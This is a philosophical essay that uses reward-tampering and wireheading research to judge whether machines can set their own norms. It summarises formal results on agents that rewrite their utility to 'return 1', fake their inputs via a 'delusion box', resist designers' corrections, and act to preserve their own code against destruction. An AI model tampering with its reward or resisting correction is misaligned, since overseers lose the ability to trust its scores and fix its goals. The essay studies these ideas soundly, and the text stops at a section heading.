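# Reward tampering and wireheading as evidence on whether machines can set their own norms

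## The argument and the terms it uses

Reward tampering occurs when an artificial agent interferes with the process that scores its performance. AI safety researchers study it mainly as a way a machine might stop serving the purpose its designers gave it. It also bears on the philosophical question of whether a machine could set its own standards of conduct, because a machine free to change its standards might choose one that it always meets.

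*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical agent that plays chess through a text interface. The agent submits moves as text and gets back a description of the board and a number between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. The designers set the agent to make that number as high as possible and expect it to look for good moves. But a bug in the interface also lets it submit a command that replaces its rule for valuing outcomes. The agent changes the rule to "return 1". From then on it gives a win, a loss and an abandoned game the same perfect score, and it only has to make sure that nobody restores the old rule.

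### Reward, utility and tampering

The number that the chess player receives is its reward, a score for how well a learning system is doing. A utility function assigns a value to each course of events, and the agent tries to maximize that value. A reward comes from outside the agent, whereas a utility function can depend on anything in the agent's history, including its own actions. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, the utility function returns the latest reward.

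The function "return 1" is so attractive because it guarantees the highest possible value. In the 2016 model, the utility function u gives every moment a value between 0 and 1, and the value of an endless future is the sum u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …, where γ is a number below 1 that makes later moments count for less. Since no moment can be worth more than 1, no future can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. An agent that plays real chess falls short of this maximum whenever it loses, but "return 1" always reaches it because it is a trivial standard, meaning one that every outcome satisfies.

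Designers choose a reward because it tracks something they want, and tampering breaks that connection. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the reward that the designers intend from the reward that the agent observes. The process that produces the observed reward includes a program that computes it, sensors that supply the program with information, and sometimes a channel through which users correct the program. Reward tampering means interfering with this process instead of doing what the designers meant the reward to track. The agent can replace the program, which is called objective rewriting, or falsify the information the program receives, which is called input tampering.

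In the 2019 paper's running example, an agent on a grid earns a point for every diamond in a goal area and loses a point for every rock. The agent would be rewriting its objective if it edited the scoring program so that rocks earned points. Feeding that program a false picture of a goal area full of diamonds would be tampering with the input.

Neither form includes what Everitt and colleagues call "gaming", where the agent exploits a badly written reward but leaves the process intact. A chess player that shuffled a rook back and forth forever to collect reward for legal moves would be gaming. The distinction between gaming and tampering matters here because gaming leaves the standard in place, so the player can still make an illegal move and lose by it. "Reward hacking" is the usual umbrella term. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) places reward tampering under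 it, in the same class as rewriting software tests and tricks with camera angles.

Wireheading is an extreme form of reward tampering in which the agent secures the highest reward directly and neglects everything else. Herd, Read and colleagues, in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, trace the word to a 1969 science-fiction story by Larry Niven, which drew on experiments with electrodes in the brains of animals. Authors have never agreed on exactly what it covers. In the paper with the chess player, Everitt and colleagues use "wireheading" only for an agent that subverts the evidence or reward coming from its environment. They exclude the rewriting of a utility function, so by their usage the chess player does not wirehead. A companion paper, Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), likewise treats the problem as shortcutting the reward sensor.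 But the 2019 paper mentions "wireheading" as a name for tampering with the reward program, which is nearly the opposite.

Other authors define wireheading more broadly. Herd and colleagues use the word both for an agent that edits its motivations and for one that edits its picture of the world so that its goals seem fulfilled. Yampolskiy's definition, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, is the broadest. He includes any direct triggering of a reward system, and gives counterfeit money and cheating at school as human examples. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines it narrowly again, as tampering with the channel through which an agent's reward is observed.

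The distinction matters because the same act can fall on either side of it. Suppose the chess player alters the chess program so that it reports a win after every move. On the 2016 model, the agent has falsified its evidence, since the reward is part of what it observes, but on the 2019 model it has rewritten its objective, since the chess program computes the reward. To judge whether an agent sets its own standards, we need to look at what it is trying to achieve. An agent whose standard is to win at chess still has that standard after faking victories, and fails to meet it, whereas an agent whose standard is to receive a high number meets it by faking them. Only rewriting the objective removes the standard itself, so evidence of input tampering bears less directly on the argument than it may seem to.

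### Norms and self-legislation

A norm is a standard that an agent's conduct can meet or fail to meet. "Win the game" is a norm for a chess player, but a rule that scores every game 1 is not, because no game could fall short of it. An agent self-legislates when it sets the norms by which its own conduct counts as good or bad.

In engineering, "autonomy" means working unsupervised, which *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) lists as "independent operation". In philosophy, it means self-legislation, which Kant called giving oneself the law. Totschnig argues in *Fully autonomous AI* (2019) that no agent with a predetermined and immutable goal is autonomous in this philosophical sense.

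A self-driving car therefore lacks autonomy in the philosophical sense even if nobody ever touches the wheel. As an example of an agent that would have it, Totschnig describes one that decides by itself to devote its efforts to knowledge or justice.

### The argument in six steps

The argument that reward tampering counts against self-legislation in machines is a reconstruction. It draws on ethics, the theory of artificial agents, and enactive biology, a school of thought that explains mind and purpose by how living things maintain themselves.

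1. To set its own norms, an agent must be able to revise them.
2. An agent able to revise its standard does best by adopting a trivial one.
3. No conduct can fail a trivial standard, so a trivial standard is no norm.
4. An unlimited power of revision therefore destroys self-legislation.
5. What saves self-legislation must be a fixed stake: something the agent can lose and cannot protect merely by changing how it evaluates things.
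6. Organisms have a fixed stake in death, and present machines have none.

If all six hold, present machines cannot set norms for themselves, and giving them more freedom to rewrite their goals would not help.

In *Saving Machines From Themselves*, Suber (2002) argues for the power of revision that step 1 demands. He compares a machine that gains the power to rewrite its own code to Canada in 1982, when Canadians won the right to amend their constitution without petitioning the British Parliament. Before that change, in his comparison, the machine's desires were like a constitution controlled by a foreign power. People seldom invent their norms, however. They find them in a tradition and acknowledge some of them as binding. This is an objection to step 1, but a weaker form of the step survives it, because acknowledgement means little in someone who could not have refused.

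The evidence on this step is philosophical. Part of it concerns whether a rule can bind a person who is free to cancel it. Another part is the finality argument, according to which a rational agent never changes its final goal, because changing it would serve that goal badly. If this argument is right, a machine could have the power that step 1 requires but never have a reason to use it. Totschnig rejects the argument as resting on questionable assumptions about what goals and values are.

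The argument depends mostly on step 2, the claim that the agent does best by adopting a trivial standard. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the basic reasoning: for a learner that can change its own hardware and software, the most efficient way to get reward is to make the reward mechanism always give the maximum. But "does best" is ambiguous. Herd and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary implant that keeps its owner in ecstasy permanently, pausing only for physical needs. Someone who adds up future reward will accept the implant, while someone who considers present goals will refuse it because those goals would go unfulfilled. Likewise, whether "return 1" is the chess player's best move depends on whether it values the future by the rule it will have then or the rule it has now.

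This reply to step 2 relies on an agent that judges every change by its present goal. Such an agent has good reason to refuse the trivial standard, but it has much the same reason to refuse any other new goal, so it keeps its norm by never using its power to revise it. Whether this leaves room for self-legislation is a hard question. I don't think the objection clearly favors either side.

Four kinds of evidence are relevant to step 2. The first is proofs about what idealised agents would do under stated assumptions. The 2016 paper by Everitt and colleagues, for example, defines three kinds of agent that differ in how they take account of changes to themselves. The second is training experiments in which language models can grade their own work. The third is records of deployed or experimental systems that interfered with their scoring, and the fourth is studies of animals and people who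 could stimulate their own brains. Each kind has limits. For instance, a training experiment shows what a learning process reinforces, which may differ from what an agent would choose if it could weigh its standards against each other.

Revision may also never reach a trivial standard. Suber describes "desire surfing", in which a machine rewrites its code to pursue one desire, acquires another as a side effect, rewrites its code to pursue that one, and so on. He sees no reason why this could not continue indefinitely. Such a machine would always have a standard that it could fail, though it might end up with desires that are abhorrent by its earlier standards.

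Step 3, that a trivial standard is no norm, follows from the definition of a norm, so no experiment could overturn it. But it applies to fewer cases than it seems to. An easy standard is still a norm as long as some conduct would violate it, so a machine that lowers its standards has not abolished them. Even the chess player is an awkward case. Its new rule, "return 1", rates every outcome as perfect, so the rule gives it no reason to guard against repair. The reason must come from a further standard, that the agent's future evaluations be high, which the agent would fail if someone restored the old rule. Rewriting a utility function may therefore leave a higher-level norm in place.

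Step 4 follows from the first three steps only if it includes the word "unlimited". Under step 1, self-legislation requires some power to revise one's norms, but not necessarily the power to revise all of them at once. An agent could perhaps revise most of its norms while being unable to change a few.

Step 5 fills that gap with a fixed stake, but other things might fill it, such as a locked portion of the code or other people who hold the agent to its word. The argument has to rule these out to show that only a stake will do. A limit on what the machine can do is not enough to fill the gap. Suber notes that hardware constrains even a machine with complete power over its code, since a data structure that keeps doubling will eventually exhaust the memory. The machine can end that frustration by dropping the goal of a larger structure, but it cannot escape destruction by changing what it values.

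*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) makes the idea more exact by describing a terminal state as one in which an agent's sensors, actuators and decision rule no longer function, so that its capacity to act or recover falls to zero. By contrast, a program that loses an Atari game has not failed from its own perspective, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* observes, because it goes straight back to the start and plays again.

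Step 6 combines a claim about life with a claim about machines. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, describe the enactive view that an organism must keep maintaining itself, so its dealings with the world can go well or badly for it without anyone imposing a standard from outside. Enactive writers call this condition precariousness: the system ceases to exist unless its own activity keeps renewing it. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, someone else still supplies the reward function that sets the criteria of success, and Rafiee and Sutton judge full autonomy in the enactive sense "unrealized". The critical question is whether an organism's ability to die gives it a standard it ought to meet, or is only a fact about what can happen to it. Biologists can describe how an organism depends on maintaining itself, but deriving a standard of conduct from that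 dependence requires a philosophical argument.

The claim about machines is easier to test, and it may not stay true. Villalobos and Dewhurst (2017), in *Enactive autonomy in computational systems*, argue that a physical computer can meet classical enactive criteria for autonomy and suggest that a precarious one could be designed. Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLife*, have tried something in this direction with six language-model agents. Each call to the model uses up some of an agent's budget, and the researchers treat the agent as dead when its budget runs out. It is debatable whether this is a fixed stake. If someone can refill the budget and restore the agent's files, its death looks more like the end of an Atari game than the death of an organism.

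### Necessary and sufficient stakes

Under step 5, an agent needs a fixed stake to set its own norms, but having one may not be enough. A bacterium can die, for example, but few people would conclude from this that it sets its own norms. Masumori and colleagues gave their agents something to lose without claiming that the agents are fully autonomous.

The two claims call for different evidence. A machine that had a real stake in its survival and still only followed the goals its designers gave it would refute sufficiency but not step 5. Refuting step 5 would require an agent that had no fixed stake, revised its own standards, could fail the new ones, and did not end up with a trivial one. Even if a stake is necessary, it remains open whether it must be the death of a living body. Rafiee and Sutton ask what self-maintenance would mean for an artificial agent, and name battery state, hardware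 integrity and learned competence as candidates.

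## Proofs about agents that can rewrite their own goals

According to step 2 of the argument, an agent that can revise its standard does best by adopting a trivial one. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) claimed nearly the opposite, that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. He called this tendency a "drive" because it would be present unless designers explicitly counteracted it.

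In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his conference presentation of the paper, Omohundro explained that a change of goal alters everything a system does from then on. He imagines an agent that loves books and acquires, through a mutation or a malicious suggestion, the goal of burning them. By its original goal, this is worse than becoming idle, because the agent will now work against that goal. An agent that can foresee this will protect its goal from change. The finality argument is the same point applied to rational agents in general.

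Omohundro allowed three exceptions. An agent whose utility is the total time its stored utility function has the value zero should rewrite that function. An agent short of memory might delete parts of a bulky utility function that it never expects to use. An agent in a conflict might give itself a desire to retaliate even when doing so harms itself, and reveal this to its opponents, because they will be deterred if they believe the threat. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) added cases of bargaining. For example, a very poor system might accept payment for adopting the goal of promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction.

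### Two earlier results

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) had already described a theoretical program that preserves its goal in this way. A Gödel machine runs ordinary problem-solving software alongside a searcher that looks for proofs about the machine itself. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, initial code, environment and utility function. It carries out a rewrite when the searcher proves that doing so would bring more utility than leaving the code as it is. It can rewrite any part of its software, including the proof searcher and even the utility function.

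But the machine has to evaluate a new utility function by its current one. Schmidhuber argues that it could not switch to a "bogus" function with large but unfounded rewards, because it would first have to prove that the switch was useful by its current function. The proof also has to account for later rewrites, so one acceptable change cannot lead to a series of bad ones.

In some environments, a Gödel machine earns the most reward by repeating one action forever, as fast as possible. Schmidhuber notes that the machine may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. It would still have its goal but could no longer revise that goal or any other part of itself.

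In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proved a related result for agents that choose, at every step, both an action and the policy they will follow next. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every possible history. He proved that such an agent never changes its policy if it discounts the future at a constant rate, its environment can neither read nor write its program, and it changes itself only for a strict improvement. The proof is by contradiction. If switching to another policy were better, that policy would also have to do better at some later step, but the agent's own policy already makes the best available choice at every step.

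This result depends heavily on the assumption that an agent modifies itself only when the change is a strict improvement, so every tie favors staying the same. Hibbard therefore shows that a rational agent can choose not to modify itself, but not that every rational agent will.

### A model in which every action also chooses a goal

Everitt and colleagues wanted to close that gap and to find out when goal preservation fails. In their 2016 model, an agent and its environment take turns. At each step t the agent acts, and the environment responds with a percept eₜ. For the chess player, the percept is a description of the board together with a reward. The action has two parts:

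aₜ = (ǎₜ, uₜ₊₁)

Here ǎₜ is what the agent does in the world, such as a chess move, and uₜ₊₁ is the utility function it will have at the next step. An agent that does not modify itself chooses uₜ₊₁ = uₜ.

Everitt and colleagues deliberately exaggerate the agent's power by letting it make essentially any change to itself at any time. If an agent with that much freedom does not harm its goal, an agent with less freedom won't either. Ordinary learning does not count as a change of this kind, because a chess program that improves with practice still follows a single rule for choosing a move based on its history.

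In another version of the model, the agent chooses its next policy directly, but set theory implies that some policies cannot be among its options. A policy assigns an action to every history, and every action includes a choice of the next policy. If the agent could choose any policy, the set of policies would have to be larger than itself, which is a contradiction. The "unlimited" power of revision in step 4 therefore cannot mean the power to adopt every rule of conduct. The limit matters little in practice, because Everitt and colleagues prove that they can always add an optimal policy to the agent's options.

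The proofs also assume that the agent's record of self-modification affects neither its utility nor its beliefs about what it will observe. This rules out utility functions that penalize self-modification itself and environments in which anyone reacts to the agent's choice of goal.

### Three ways to value the future

The model has three kinds of agent, which differ only in the formula they use to value an action:

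- **Hedonistic agent:** Eᵢ[uₜ₊₁(hₜ) + γuₜ₊₂(hₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ₊₃(hₜ₊₂) + …]
- **Ignorant agent:** Eᵢ[uₜ(hₜ) + γuₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ(hₜ₊₂) + …]
- **Realistic agent:** Eᵣ[uₜ(hₜ) + γuₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ(hₜ₊₂) + …]

Here hₜ is the history of world actions and percepts up to and including step t, and uₜ(hₜ) is the value between 0 and 1 that the utility function uₜ gives to that history. As before, γ makes later moments count for less. E is the expected value, which is the average over possible futures, weighted by the probability the agent gives each one. The agent calculates this average for each action it considers, given everything that has happened so far.

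The subscript on E shows how the agent predicts its own behavior. With Eᵢ, the agent assumes its current policy will choose all its later actions, while with Eᵣ it recognizes that each later action will come from whatever policy its self-modifications have left in place.

A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function but doesn't account for how changing itself would change its behavior. Despite the name, such an agent could know that it can change itself and still value its actions by the ignorant formula. Designers are likely to build an ignorant agent if they picture it outside the world it acts on. A realistic agent uses its present utility function and accurately predicts how a changed version of itself would act.

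### What the theorems establish

Everitt and colleagues prove in Theorem 14 that, under the hedonistic formula, no policy scores higher than one that installs the utility function u = 1 at every step, whatever else the agent does in the world. Every utility in the discounted sum is then 1, so the total reaches the model's maximum of 1/(1 − γ).

Everitt and colleagues note that an equivalent theorem holds for a hedonistic agent that predicts its own conduct correctly, so the agent doesn't adopt the trivial standard only because the hedonistic formula uses Eᵢ, under which it fails to foresee that conduct. Foresight doesn't help the agent because the bad play it foresees will also get a perfect score.

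Theorem 14 shows that no standard scores higher than the trivial one, but others can score equally well. Everitt and colleagues mention, for a different purpose, a utility function that returns 1 if the agent's latest action is the one a particular policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. If the hedonistic chess player plans a series of careless moves and installs the function that rewards exactly those moves, it will also get 1 at every step. This function is a norm, since other moves would violate it. Step 2 therefore needs weakening even for hedonistic agents. They do best by adopting a standard they are certain to meet, and a trivial standard is only the simplest of these. This gives little support to self-legislation, though, because the agent has picked its norm to fit what it already planned to do.

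The theorem also depends on the maximum score of 1. Without a maximum, there would be no best standard for the agent to settle on, because it could always replace its function with one that gave a higher score. Yampolskiy describes a system that raises its reward for an action from one point to 10, 100 or 1,000,000, and eventually spends all its time adjusting its rewards.

Theorem 15 shows that the ignorant agent has no motive to modify itself and no motive to avoid doing so. The agent uses its present utility function throughout and expects its present policy to choose every later action, so a new policy or utility function doesn't enter the calculation. Two policies that choose the same world actions and differ only in one self-modification therefore have exactly the same value. As a result, the agent may ruin itself by accident. One of the paper's examples of self-modification is a Mars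 rover that runs into a rock and damages its own computer.

Theorem 16 supports Omohundro's claim, but only for realistic agents. It concerns an agent whose initial policy, π₁, is optimal by the realistic formula. Let πₜ be the policy that the agent has given itself by step t, and let h be the history so far. Then, whatever the agent has observed,

Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

where Q₁ is the realistic value of an action, judged by the original utility function u₁. In other words, the agent's later policies always choose actions that are as good, by the original goal, as the ones its first policy would have chosen.

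The proof proceeds one step at a time. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a new policy that would act badly after some percept. The agent gives every percept a probability above zero, so the chance of bad behavior makes the expected value of adopting the new policy lower than that of keeping π₁. An agent that acts optimally will therefore reject the new policy. Any policy it does adopt must be optimal too, and the same reasoning then applies to the next step.

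Unlike Hibbard, Everitt and colleagues don't need to assume that the agent breaks ties in favor of staying the same. Their agent may still change itself, for example by installing faster code that makes the same choices. It may even adopt a policy that would make it act badly in situations it will never reach. The theorem thus allows the exact form of the agent's goal to change, but only if the actions it leads to remain equally good.

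Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by the original utility function, since that is what the realistic formula measures. Theorem 16 shows that such an agent's self-modifications will not undo this, but it doesn't show that intelligent systems tend to become realistic agents.

In words, the paper's comparison of the three agents, with the main risk of each, is as follows:

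| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects later actions to come from | Attitude to changing itself | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future utility function | Its present or future policy | Favors it | Becoming an agent that cares only about survival |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | Indifferent | Damaging itself |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | Its future policy | Avoids it | Resisting modification |

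The risk posed by the hedonistic agent is a worst case. Everitt and colleagues also describe a milder outcome, in which an agent that has given itself the utility function u = 1 doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down. They don't say what would determine which outcome occurs.

### The chess player's choice

Some illustrative numbers show how the formulas lead to different decisions. Suppose γ is 0.9 and honest chess earns the player an average of 0.6 per step, so honest play is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. If the player installs "return 1", its new rule will give it 1 per step, for a total of 10. But it will no longer care which moves it makes. Suppose its careless moves would earn 0.1 per step by the original rule. They are then worth 1 in total, counting from the first move under the new rule.

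A hedonistic player compares 10 with 6 and rewrites its goal. A realistic player compares 1 with 6 and keeps its goal. An ignorant player compares 6 with 6, because it expects to keep playing honest chess even under the new rule. It might or might not rewrite its goal, and if it did, it would actually get 1.

A higher total from the trivial standard wouldn't tempt the realistic player. If γ were 0.99, the total from "return 1" would rise to 100, but the realistic player would compare honest play worth 60 with careless play worth 10, because it doesn't count the score it would give itself after the rewrite.

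All three players have the same power to rewrite their goals, so that power alone cannot explain why one of them ends up with a trivial standard. The hedonistic player does so because it judges a change to its standard by the new standard. Step 2 therefore does not hold for every agent that can revise its standard, though a weaker version holds for hedonistic agents.

Yampolskiy is less optimistic. He concludes that wireheading is still unsolved for rational self-improving systems above a certain level of capability. One reason he gives is that if nothing outside the agent validates its values, changing its values to fit the world is as valid as changing the world to fit its values. He observes that people strongly prefer to change the world, but that preference could itself change.

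This objection doesn't work against an ideal realistic agent, which would also use its present goal to judge whether to give up the preference. It would refuse, because losing the preference would lead it to abandon the goal later. But the objection is a good reason not to assume that real machines will be realistic agents. Everitt and colleagues connect the incentive to self-modify with reinforcement learning, where designers build an agent to optimize its utility at each moment. They also note that many general AI systems use reinforcement learning.

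### A goal that the agent keeps but did not choose

The realistic agent avoids a trivial standard by keeping the goal that its designers gave it. It could drop this goal at any step and never does, which one could call endorsement. Almost any goal would be endorsed in this sense, because the agent uses its current goal to decide whether to change it. A realistic agent that started with the goal of losing at chess would have as much reason to keep that goal as one that started with the goal of winning. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that safety against self-modification is little comfort if the original utility function is bad.

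The trivial goal doesn't support itself in this way. A realistic agent that started with "return 1" would value every future at 10, including futures in which it adopted another goal, so it would have no reason to keep its goal or change it. Only a hedonistic agent has a motive to keep a trivial goal, because a more demanding one might lower its future scores.

Everitt and colleagues also expect the realistic agent to resist if its designers specify u₁ wrongly and then try to fix it, because pursuing the corrected goal would score worse by u₁. In Omohundro's example, a chess robot resists even being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. If checkers took half of the chess player's time, honest play would be worth 3 instead of 6.

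An agent that is supposed to learn its values faces a similar problem. Everitt and colleagues warn that if a realistic agent learns by changing its utility function, it will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns. It may also stop exploring its environment, because exploration usually lowers expected utility. Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015) traces the difficulty to the agent already having values while it learns new ones. These values affect how willing it is to learn and how likely it is to manipulate the learning process.

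Armstrong argues that this problem is fully solved if the agent assigns probabilities to several utility functions, though he allows that such a design may be too restrictive. Hibbard describes one such design, by Dewey, in which the agent learns which utility functions in a pool of possible ones to weight most heavily. This agent could come to pursue different things without adopting a trivial standard or resisting the change. But its designers would still have chosen the pool and the weighting rule, so the agent would not have set the terms on which it revises its norms.

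Omohundro's bargaining cases come closer to an agent that revises its own norms. Suppose the chess player's owner threatens to unplug it unless it adopts the goal of playing both chess and checkers. By its present goal, the player scores 0 if it is unplugged and 3 if it divides its time between the games, so it has a good reason to adopt the new goal. The new goal is not trivial, since the player can lose at both games. Once the player has adopted it, the player will judge any further change by the new goal, so it may refuse to return to chess alone even after the threat has passed.

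Theorem 16 doesn't cover this case, because Everitt and colleagues assume that the environment never reacts to the agent's self-modifications. Under that assumption, a realistic agent gains nothing by changing its goals. If people can observe and respond to its goals, it may have reasons to revise them repeatedly. But the agent still uses its original goal to decide whether to make the first change, and in this example the pressure to change comes from the owner.

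The realistic agent is also a problem for step 5, the claim that only a fixed stake can save self-legislation from the power of revision. Theorem 16 doesn't require the agent to be able to die or to lose anything that it cannot protect by changing its values. The way the agent judges changes is enough to keep its standard from becoming trivial. A defender of the argument can reply that avoiding a trivial standard is not the same as setting one's own norms. This reply is reasonable, but it changes the argument, because the complaint is now that the realistic agent inherits its norm, not that it has none.

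These agents also do not choose how they judge changes to their goals. In the version of the model where an agent selects its next utility function, it can choose any function, but it evaluates the choice with a fixed formula that its designers supplied. The hedonistic agent cannot question whether high scores are worth having, and the realistic agent cannot question whether to judge changes by its present goal.

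### Limits of the proofs

The agents in these theorems are ideal optimizers, which always choose the best action according to their beliefs. Everitt and colleagues defend this idealization by suggesting that systems approach perfect rationality as they become more intelligent. *AI prediction case study 5*, which assesses Omohundro's claim, raises a doubt about applying such reasoning to AI systems in general. If an AI could have any motivation that a human could have, then humans should show the drives Omohundro describes. But humans do not maximize expected utility and don't often try to become more rational, so the general claim needs further assumptions.

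Omohundro gives a reason to expect machines to differ from people. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could keep travelling in circles, wasting time and energy. Competition and evolution remove such faults only when a rival is already exploiting them, whereas a machine that could inspect its own design would have an incentive to remove them all. This may be a good argument that self-improving machines will become consistent, but it doesn't show that they will become realistic agents, because the hedonistic agent is consistent too. It always prefers futures in which it gives itself higher scores.

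Schmidhuber acknowledges that a Gödel machine must ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove with the time and memory it has. In some specially constructed environments, it could never prove that any change was worthwhile, which would be part of the reason it kept its original goal.

Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent knows what its self-modifications will do, and they identify relaxing this assumption as an important next step. A real system might have to learn what a command like "return 1" does by running it, and by then it might no longer have the goal that would have made it refuse.

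The model also includes no one besides the agent who could change its utility function. Theorem 16 therefore does not prove that a realistic agent will resist correction. That prediction is a plausible but informal inference from the model's formula, and how far an agent would go to prevent correction depends on what it would lose by resisting and whether it could succeed.

The most serious gap for the chess player is input tampering. Its original utility function returns the latest reward, so the player can raise its score by faking wins without changing its goal. If every faked win brings a reward of 1, the original function assigns that future a value of 10, compared with 6 for honest play. A realistic player that refused to install "return 1" would therefore still gain by faking its wins. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't rule this out.

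In their companion paper, Everitt and Hutter express the problem as u(s) = d(u′(s)), where s is the state of the world, u′(s) is the reward before the agent interferes with it, and d describes how the agent has distorted the reward. An agent that maximizes u does best by making d always return 1. This doesn't make its utility function trivial, because u still gives a low value to any state where the reward is low and undistorted.

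Omohundro's remedy is to define the goal by what should happen in the world. A robot whose goal is to increase a register that counts its wins can increase the register directly, but a robot whose goal is to win games gains nothing by doing this.

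## Agents that can falsify their inputs and can be destroyed

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) studied input tampering in four kinds of agent. They then let the environment destroy the agent, which makes the paper relevant to step 5, the claim that only a fixed stake can save self-legislation.

### The delusion box

In Ring and Orseau's model, every observation passes through a "delusion box" before it reaches the agent. Each action has two parts, an act in the world and a program for the box to run. At first the box passes observations on unchanged, but the agent can program it to replace any observation with another. They intend the box to represent any shortcut of this kind, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers reward.

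The agent doesn't know at the start that part of its action controls a box. It has to discover this by exploring, and the argument assumes that it has already explored enough to consider the box sufficiently probable.

The first agent seeks reward, which arrives as part of each observation and lies between 0 and 1. It can program the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and let r be the average reward it expects without using the box. If it tries to use the box, it gets 1 when the box exists and at worst 0 when it doesn't, so the attempt is worth at least P. If it leaves the box alone, it gets r when the box exists and at best 1 when it doesn't, so this is worth at most

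P·r + (1 − P) = 1 − P(1 − r)

Using the box is certainly better once P is greater than 1 − P(1 − r), which rearranges to

P > 1/(2 − r)

If r is 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. At P = 0.7, using the box is worth at least 0.7 and leaving it alone is worth at most 0.65. If r is 0.9, the threshold rises to about 0.91, so an agent that already does well needs to be surer that the box exists.

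The formula gives the latest point at which the agent will turn to the box. The agent may do so much earlier, because the formula favors honesty by assuming that the agent would earn a perfect reward in any world without a box. If the agent expects a reward of 0.5 in every world, it will use the box as soon as P exceeds 0.5.

The second agent seeks a goal it can reach only once, and its utility halves with every step it takes. But it recognizes success only by its observations, so it can program the box to show the shortest series of observations that would count as success. Suppose the fake series takes 3 steps and real success would take 10. Using the box is then worth at least P/2³, while pursuing the real goal is worth at most 1/2¹⁰, so the agent will use the box if P exceeds 1/128.

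The third agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. The real world's complexity causes errors, so this agent programs the box to produce a sequence it can predict perfectly.

Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeker to a person on drugs, except that it can still reason and see the world, because it only has to falsify the reward. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker also have to replace their other observations, which blinds them.

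The fourth agent seeks knowledge. It does best when its observations rule out as many as possible of the environments it once thought it might be in. The output of a program it wrote can't help it tell one environment with a box from another, so using the box constantly would stop it from learning. Ring and Orseau conclude that the optimal version of this agent, which already knows how its environment works, "will not consistently use" the box, though it may use it occasionally.

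Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) qualifies that conclusion by pointing out that the knowledge-seeker may prefer real observations if the box cannot generate all observations at random with equal probability. A box that could produce pure noise might give the agent endless surprises without teaching it anything about the world.

The knowledge-seeker and the realistic agent both keep a demanding standard without any fixed stake. The realistic agent judges changes to itself by its present goal. The content of the knowledge-seeker's standard is enough to make constantly faking its inputs unrewarding.

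The other three agents also keep their standards, because tampering with their inputs doesn't change their objectives. But the box lets them meet those standards without doing anything their designers wanted.

### When the environment can destroy the agent

So far, these agents risk nothing by using the box, because nothing can harm them. Ring and Orseau's companion paper, *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011), had introduced a form of death. The environment in that paper could read an agent's code but not alter it, but the agent could still die in a sense by changing its own code so that it no longer pursued its utility function.

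LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes a thought experiment that tempts an agent to turn itself into a program that repeats some default action from then on. In return, the agent can have a larger reward than it could get in any other way. An agent that maximizes reward accepts. If it has misunderstood the offer, it ends up with very little reward and can no longer correct the mistake.

In the paper with the delusion box, the environment can also write to the agent's code. At each step, the agent now chooses a program for the box, an action in the world, and the code to run next. The environment then returns an observation and the code that will actually run, which may differ from the code the agent chose.

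For comparison, Ring and Orseau use a survival agent, whose utility is 1 whenever its code is the same as its original code and 0 otherwise. It has a reason to learn about its surroundings, because knowledge helps it avoid danger, but it can also learn too little. Suppose one action causes the environment to delete the agent's code for a step and then restore it. Once the agent considers this probable enough, it will never try that action again, so it won't find out if the action later becomes harmless.

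Their main result is that an optimal reward-seeker can behave exactly like a survival agent. They argue for it in a special case with only two possible programs, the original reward-seeker and a "simpleton". The simpleton always takes the same action and always sets the box to report a reward of 0. The reward-seeker can fake its reward and still receive full information about the world, including the reward it would have received without the box. Finally, the agents are optimal ones that already know their environment. The equivalence then follows in four steps:

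1. Both agents look equally far ahead and give future moments the same weight, so they can differ only in what they count as success at each moment.
2. If the reward-seeker's code is intact, it sets the box to report 1. A lower reward would mean that it was not acting optimally.
3. If its code is not intact, the simpleton is running, and the reward is 0.
4. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the original code is intact, which is also exactly when the survival agent scores 1. Two agents that maximize the same total will make the same choices.

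Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments" because most of them are not proven theorems. They argue, but don't prove, that the equivalence holds more generally and that a reward-seeker that has to learn about its environment will behave like a survival agent in the limit.

The other agents are harder to classify once they can be destroyed. A goal-seeker may have to watch the world to stay alive, which conflicts with faking its observations. Ring and Orseau think it will either pursue its goal honestly or first find a safe state in which to use the delusion box, perhaps by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The prediction-seeker has a similar dilemma, since learning about threats means making prediction errors. The knowledge-seeker also protects its code, but it doesn't become a survival agent, because staying intact is not enough to keep it learning.

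### Survival as a stake

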